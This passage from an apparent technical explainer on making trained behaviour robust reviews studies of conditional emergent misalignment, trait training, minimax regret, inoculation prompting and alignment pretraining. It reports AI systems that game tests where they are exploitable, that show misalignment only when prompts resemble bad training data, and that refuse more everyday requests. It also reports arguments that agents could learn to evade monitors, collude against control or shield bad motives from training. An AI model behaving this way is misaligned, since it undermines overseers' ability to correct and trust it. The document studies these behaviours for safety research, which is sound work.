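### Misalignment that comes back with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only make it depend on context. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

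They also combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, either by mixing the two or by training on the conversations afterwards. They then asked eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o.

| Training data | Plain questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
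| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | About 0.04% | 0.41% |

In the first two rows, a tenth of the data was enough to make the model look almost perfectly aligned in the standard test, but a quarter of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the bad data. Mixing the two kinds of data encourages the model to distinguish them, which makes $c$ in the earlier formula much larger. At 20% insecure code, the coding instruction multiplied the odds of misalignment by at least 70.

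The third row is more encouraging than the researchers' summary suggests. The later training removed nearly all of the misalignment, with or without the coding instruction. The researchers stress that the rate is still ten times higher with the instruction. However, training on insecure code alone had produced rates of roughly 20% without the instruction and 65% with it, an odds ratio of 7.4, so a ratio near ten is about what we would expect if the conversations had lowered $b$ and left $c$ unchanged. The ratio is also very uncertain, because with eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers and 0.04% is one.

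Corrective training doesn't always work this well. In Anthropic's experiment, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests. Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Much less remained in their own experiment. This difference is expected from the mechanism when the corrective data leave out a whole type of task.

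The cue can also come from data that look harmless. In another data set, users asked for insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. GPT-4.1 seemed unaffected after training on it, but when the general questions came with a similar explanation, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). The researchers found related problems with inoculation prompting, a remedy discussed in the next section.

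All of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. They still imply that developers should write test prompts that share the format and subject of each part of the training data, especially any part that might contain bad examples.

A developer who can change the model's parameters can also tell suppression from removal by scaling up the changes from fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues found that a weak KL penalty could produce a model with no visible misalignment outside medicine, but general misalignment appeared when they scaled up the changes. It did not appear in models trained with a stronger penalty. This test takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to guess the cue.

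### Can good behaviour be made to persist?

If bad behaviour can spread and persist, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

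The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits on the same conversations, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked. The reward therefore mattered, not just the choice of conversations.

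Some of the gain may come from the model recognising tests. On the 16 evaluations built from real user data, the average improvement was 3.6 points, well below the overall average. The model also refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%, although it did better when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

To test persistence, they first instructed each model to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to instructions to be a careful adviser, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become harder to steer.

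They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, much as Turner and colleagues had done. The table shows how far each score fell on a 0–1 scale.

| Evaluation | Model with no reinforcement learning | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

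The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice from the harmful data almost as thoroughly as the other model, but the damage spread much less to other areas. The trait training seems to have made it easier to reach the narrow solution of giving bad advice only about medicine.

This last comparison has an important weakness. The other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the result might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would fine-tune the model trained on the standard mixture alone. The study also used only one kind of harmful data, and many of its evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so others can't easily check them.

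The result also seems to conflict with elasticity, since Ji and colleagues found that more training on good behaviour left models behaving worse after harmful fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in the type and scale of training and in the models used, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. If long reinforcement learning makes behaviour harder to remove, it may also make an exploit that the reward happened to favour harder to remove. A developer should therefore run the other checks before trying to make a behaviour permanent.

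## Choose training that makes the behaviour hold

The remedy depends on which check the behaviour failed. If a rival strategy earns more reward in training, the developer should first repair the reward or the grader. A KL penalty or early stopping can keep a run from reaching the rival strategy, but selection for that strategy resumes once training continues without them. Most of the methods below are instead for cases where the wanted behaviour does well in training but might fail after a change.

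### Vary the false cue as well as the scenery

Domain randomisation trains an agent on environments drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with a new batch at each update. A robot might train in a simulator that varies friction and lighting. For games, the method usually involves procedural generation, in which a program builds new levels from random choices. Domain randomisation protects against new inputs and new dynamics within the range of the variation. It requires a simulator or generator, and usually more training, because the agent must learn to handle the whole range.

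Varying the training levels helps an agent separate a cue from the goal only if following the cue fails to reach the goal in some of them. The CoinRun agents trained on randomly generated levels, but running right led to the coin in all of them, so the agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such levels need to be. In one maze, a mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. Under ordinary domain randomisation, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. In another maze, the false cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough, so a percentage that works for one task may be too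 low for another.

Rare levels have little influence on training because failing them barely lowers the average reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always fails there loses at most 0.01 of its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a run stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and levels where the false cue and the true goal differ make up no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of training, the trained policy can follow the false cue everywhere. Much longer training made the mouse only slightly more robust in the maze with the dish.

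A developer who knows the false cue can vary it often and independently of the goal. Shuffling the answers did this for the language models that had learned to choose option A. A cue that nobody has noticed is harder to deal with. Varying other features of the training could then make things worse, because the agent would learn to pursue the wrong goal more skilfully.

### Train for the worst environment

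Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does best in the least favourable environment of some set $\mathcal{P}$. With $J_p(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ in environment $p$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ J_p(\pi).$$

Distributionally robust training applies the same idea to the make-up of the data. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and let the weights $q_g$ add up to 1. The objective is

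$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

The worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm gradually raises the weight of groups where the model does badly.

Suppose the coding agent can exploit the tests on 90% of its training tasks. On the other 10%, the developer has locked the tests, so the exploit earns no reward.

| Strategy | Open tests | Locked tests | Average | Worst case |
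|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Always solve faithfully | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Exploit open tests, solve the rest | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

Of the first two strategies, exploiting has the higher average reward, but faithful solving does better in the worst case. Faithful solving would also have the higher average if more than 20% of the tasks had locked tests. But an agent that can tell whether the tests are locked can use the third strategy, which has the highest average and ties with faithful solving in the worst case. Worst-case training therefore can't remove an exploit that earns more reward wherever it is available.

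The method also gives up some reward in common environments to do better in rare ones, and it protects the agent only within the set the developer chose. If the set is too narrow, it leaves out the shift that actually occurs. A very wide set may include impossible tasks, on which every strategy earns 0. The worst case is then 0 whatever the agent does, so the objective no longer favours any strategy.

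### Look for the environments with the most regret

Regret avoids the problem of impossible tasks. An agent's regret in an environment is the best return that any policy could earn there minus the return the agent earns, so an impossible task causes no regret. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Bigl[\max_{\pi'}J_p(\pi')-J_p(\pi)\Bigr].$$

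A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret in levels where the cheese is in the corner and high regret in levels where it is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore find the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, even if nobody has identified the corner as a false cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret solution comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under every distribution of levels in the set. The basic theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in.

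One of the two search methods tested stores the levels with the highest regret and replays them, and the other also makes small random edits to those levels. In the maze with the corner, every version led the mouse to the cheese when only 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The version with edits, combined with an exact calculation of the best possible return, worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goal from the cue.

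Developers can rarely calculate the best possible return exactly, so a practical substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. However, an agent that has never done well in a level will then appear to have little regret there. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary randomisation in a game about keys and chests. Replay also can't find an informative level that never appears in training. The editing method could handle that case only if its edits could create such levels.

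The approach assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish one strategy from another. For the coding agent, the largest regret is 0.8 for always exploiting, 0.2 for solving faithfully and 0 for exploiting only the open tests, so minimax regret would favour the last. All the evidence comes from small mazes. Extending the method to language models would require a way to write varied tasks and estimate how well an agent could do on each.

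### Pay the agent to keep its options open

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading its probability over several actions. With $\tau$ for the size of the bonus and $H$ for entropy, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\tau H\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return over a certain set of altered rewards. In a version of one of its examples, an agent chooses between a route worth 2 and a route worth 1. An opponent can cut these rewards by $d_1$ and $d_2$, as long as $e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}\le 4$. If the agent always takes the better route, the opponent can reduce its reward to about 0.61. With $\tau=1$, the agent takes the better route 73% of the time, and the opponent's most damaging choice leaves both routes worth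 0.93. If the rewards are not altered, this agent earns 1.73 on average, compared with 2 for always taking the better route.

The guarantee for changed dynamics is weaker. To guarantee a good return under such changes, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original reward and a term for how random each transition is. Calculating that term requires knowing the dynamics, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The theorem covers a wider range of changes when the policy has higher entropy, so a small entropy bonus may give little protection.

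Experiments support this. Researchers trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The robot trained without a bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with a bonus used many routes and often got past. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both agents coped with small shifts, only the one trained with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. When the researchers moved the puck mid-attempt, only the largest bonus they tried protected against large displacements.

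Choosing the right training reward can be as hard as finding a robust policy directly. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, training on some reward with an entropy bonus produces the policy with the best worst-case performance. The proof constructs that reward from the policy, so the developer would have to find the policy first.

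An entropy bonus also doesn't correct an agent's reliance on a false cue, since the agent could learn many routes to the wrong end of a CoinRun level. The bonus can also keep an unwanted strategy in use. It is suited to tasks that have several good solutions, where a change might block some of them.

### Look for features that hold everywhere

Invariance methods train on several labelled environments and aim to find features that relate to the answer in the same way in all of them. Data from clinics with different marking habits, for example, might show that doctors' ink marks are an unreliable guide for the skin-cancer network that relied on them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a network if the best final classifier for its features differs between environments. CORAL matches the features' averages and covariances across environments.

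These methods directly target a changed link between cue and goal, but early claims for them did not hold up well. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight specialised methods with plain training on seven image datasets, with the same tuning effort for each. They trained 45,900 networks and tested each on an environment absent from its training data. Average accuracy was 67.0% for plain training, 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for a distributionally robust method and 67.2% for CORAL. No method beat plain training by as much as one point.

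One result suggests a reason. In a dataset of coloured digits, colour helps to predict the label, but the relationship changes between environments. When the researchers chose each method's settings using images from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they chose them using images from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. IRM could learn to rely less on colour, but the researchers couldn't use the training environments to identify the settings that achieved this. A developer who doesn't know the future environment has the same difficulty.

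Later results are mixed. *EMGBench* (2024) found that IRM and CORAL performed about as well as plain training on muscle-signal recordings. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) introduced a method that combines the two approaches. It beat plain training on most of the datasets tested, though the researchers were evaluating their own method. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) does almost the opposite by telling the classifier which environment an image comes from. This usually helped, but one of the largest models had an accuracy of 98.59% with or without it.

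A high average score with a large model can also hide poor results on difficult cases. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) used models that had already learned to match images with captions. It split the test images into those that a model matched well with the correct label before any further training and those it matched badly. All the methods tested did poorly on the second group, and recent methods did no better than older ones. A developer should check whether a method works on cases that the original model handled badly.

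All these tests used classifiers, so they provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps. For now, an invariance method is worth trying only alongside plain training that is tuned just as carefully.

### Shape a language model before reinforcement learning

When several strategies earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common usually keeps or extends its lead. This suggests giving the desired strategy a head start. In a simulation by Geodesic with two equally rewarded motives, the agent behaved well in a new environment only if the good motive had started with a lead.

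Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added invented documents about AI systems to the text the models first learned from, at about 1% of the total. In some documents the AI behaved well in a high-stakes situation, and in others it behaved badly. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in several thousand scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any later training.

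| Training text | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on standard tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of the first stage of training.

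These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the later training did not include reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested models after reinforcement learning. The researchers gave two copies of a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini 230,000 of the same documents, about good AI for one copy and bad AI for the other, and gave a third copy none. All three copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

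On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most of the chat tests, the models trained on documents about good and bad AI behaved similarly, and both behaved at least as well as the model trained without the documents. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the documents behaves well, but has no firm explanation.

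The negative result applies to one amount of training data and one kind of document. OpenAI trained its models on about 340 million tokens of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of the amount that Tice and colleagues used, and did so late in training. Still, the negative result is more relevant for a developer who plans a lot of reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes the related point that longer reinforcement learning can wear away any initial trait that earns low reward. Shaping is therefore a better remedy when the wanted and unwanted behaviours earn equal reward than when an exploit earns more. Training the wanted traits during reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits, currently has better support.

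### Tell the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting addresses cheating that developers can't fully prevent in training. Developers instruct the model to exploit the grader during training and leave out the instruction in deployment. A model that cheats in training is then doing what its developers asked, so cheating should be less likely to teach it a general habit of disobedience.

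In the formula from the previous section, the model's tendency to cheat in training is $b+c$, where $b$ is its general tendency and $c$ applies only with the instruction. The developer wants training to raise $c$ and leave $b$ alone. But if every training prompt contains the instruction, the reward depends only on the sum, so it can't determine how much of the increase goes to each term. Redwood Research suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the instruction, on tasks where the developer trusts the grader, which would put direct pressure on $b$.

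In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, learning to cheat led a model to misbehave more widely. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. This is good evidence that the remedy, known as inoculation, works in one setting. The replications with open models found little wider misbehaviour, so they can't show how well inoculation works in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still misbehave when a later prompt resembles the training context.

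The inoculation instruction is meant to protect the model's motives from the training reward. Redwood Research warns that a model that learns this might protect its own motives from training in the same way, including bad ones. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it is a reason to test inoculated models for deception as well as cheating.

### Keep training on recent tasks

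Regular training on tasks from deployment addresses changes that no one predicted. Gains from reinforcement learning often transfer poorly, so it helps to train on the situations that people now bring to the agent. The simulation of repeated deployment on planning puzzles also offers some support for this approach.

But the method always relies on past data, as the yearly retraining experiment showed, and an agent that changes its own environment can make even the newest data out of date.

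Redwood Research describes some risks of training more capable agents. If developers train against each instance of bad behaviour they notice, the agent may learn to misbehave in ways they don't notice. Training on tasks where a monitor blocks some actions may teach the agent how to get past the monitor. If the reward depends on the success of a whole deployment, copies of the agent may have a reason to cooperate in undermining their developers' control. But regular training also reduces how far an agent's behaviour can drift between updates, because each update makes behaviour that scores badly less likely.

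Inoculation prompting is also a less natural fit here, because users' real requests don't contain the instruction to cheat. The developer would have to add it to the record afterwards, so the model would train on attempts it had made without that instruction. Redwood Research expects this to be less effective.

A developer can check whether the updates are keeping up by testing each new model on the following month's tasks before training on them. Keeping some recent tasks permanently out of training, and having people check the results carefully, would help detect problems that the usual grader misses.

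### Match the method to the weakness

The table lists a first method to try for each weakness. Each test in the table should use environments, prompts or opponents that were not used in training, and include a comparison model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

| Weakness | Method | Test that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A bad strategy earns more than the wanted one | Repair the grader or block the exploit | A model that starts out using the exploit stops using it as training continues |
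| A rare kind of opponent beats the agent | Train against opponents built to beat it | A newly trained opponent, given just as much training, still fails |
| The agent follows a false cue that the developer knows | Vary the cue independently of the goal | The agent reaches the goal where cue and goal conflict |
| The agent may follow an unknown false cue | Minimax regret, if the reward is reliable | The agent also succeeds in conflicts that the search program did not create |
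| The agent does badly in one known type of environment | Worst-case or distributionally robust training | The lowest score rises, at an acceptable cost to the average |
| A small change blocks the agent's usual solution | An entropy bonus | Success falls slowly as obstacles or displacements grow |
| A cue works differently in each training environment | An invariance method, compared with plain training | It beats equally well-tuned plain training in an environment that nobody used to choose settings |
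| Several motives earn the same reward | Shaping before reinforcement learning, then trait training during it | The difference remains in realistic agent tasks after all the reinforcement learning |
| Cheating in training spreads to other behaviour | Inoculation prompting, while repairing the grader | Misbehaviour stays rare without the instruction and with prompts that resemble it |
| People's tasks keep changing | Regular training on recent tasks | Scores hold up on the next month's tasks before the model trains on them |
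| Later fine-tuning removes a good behaviour | Trait training during reinforcement learning | The behaviour survives the same harmful fine-tuning better than in the comparison model |
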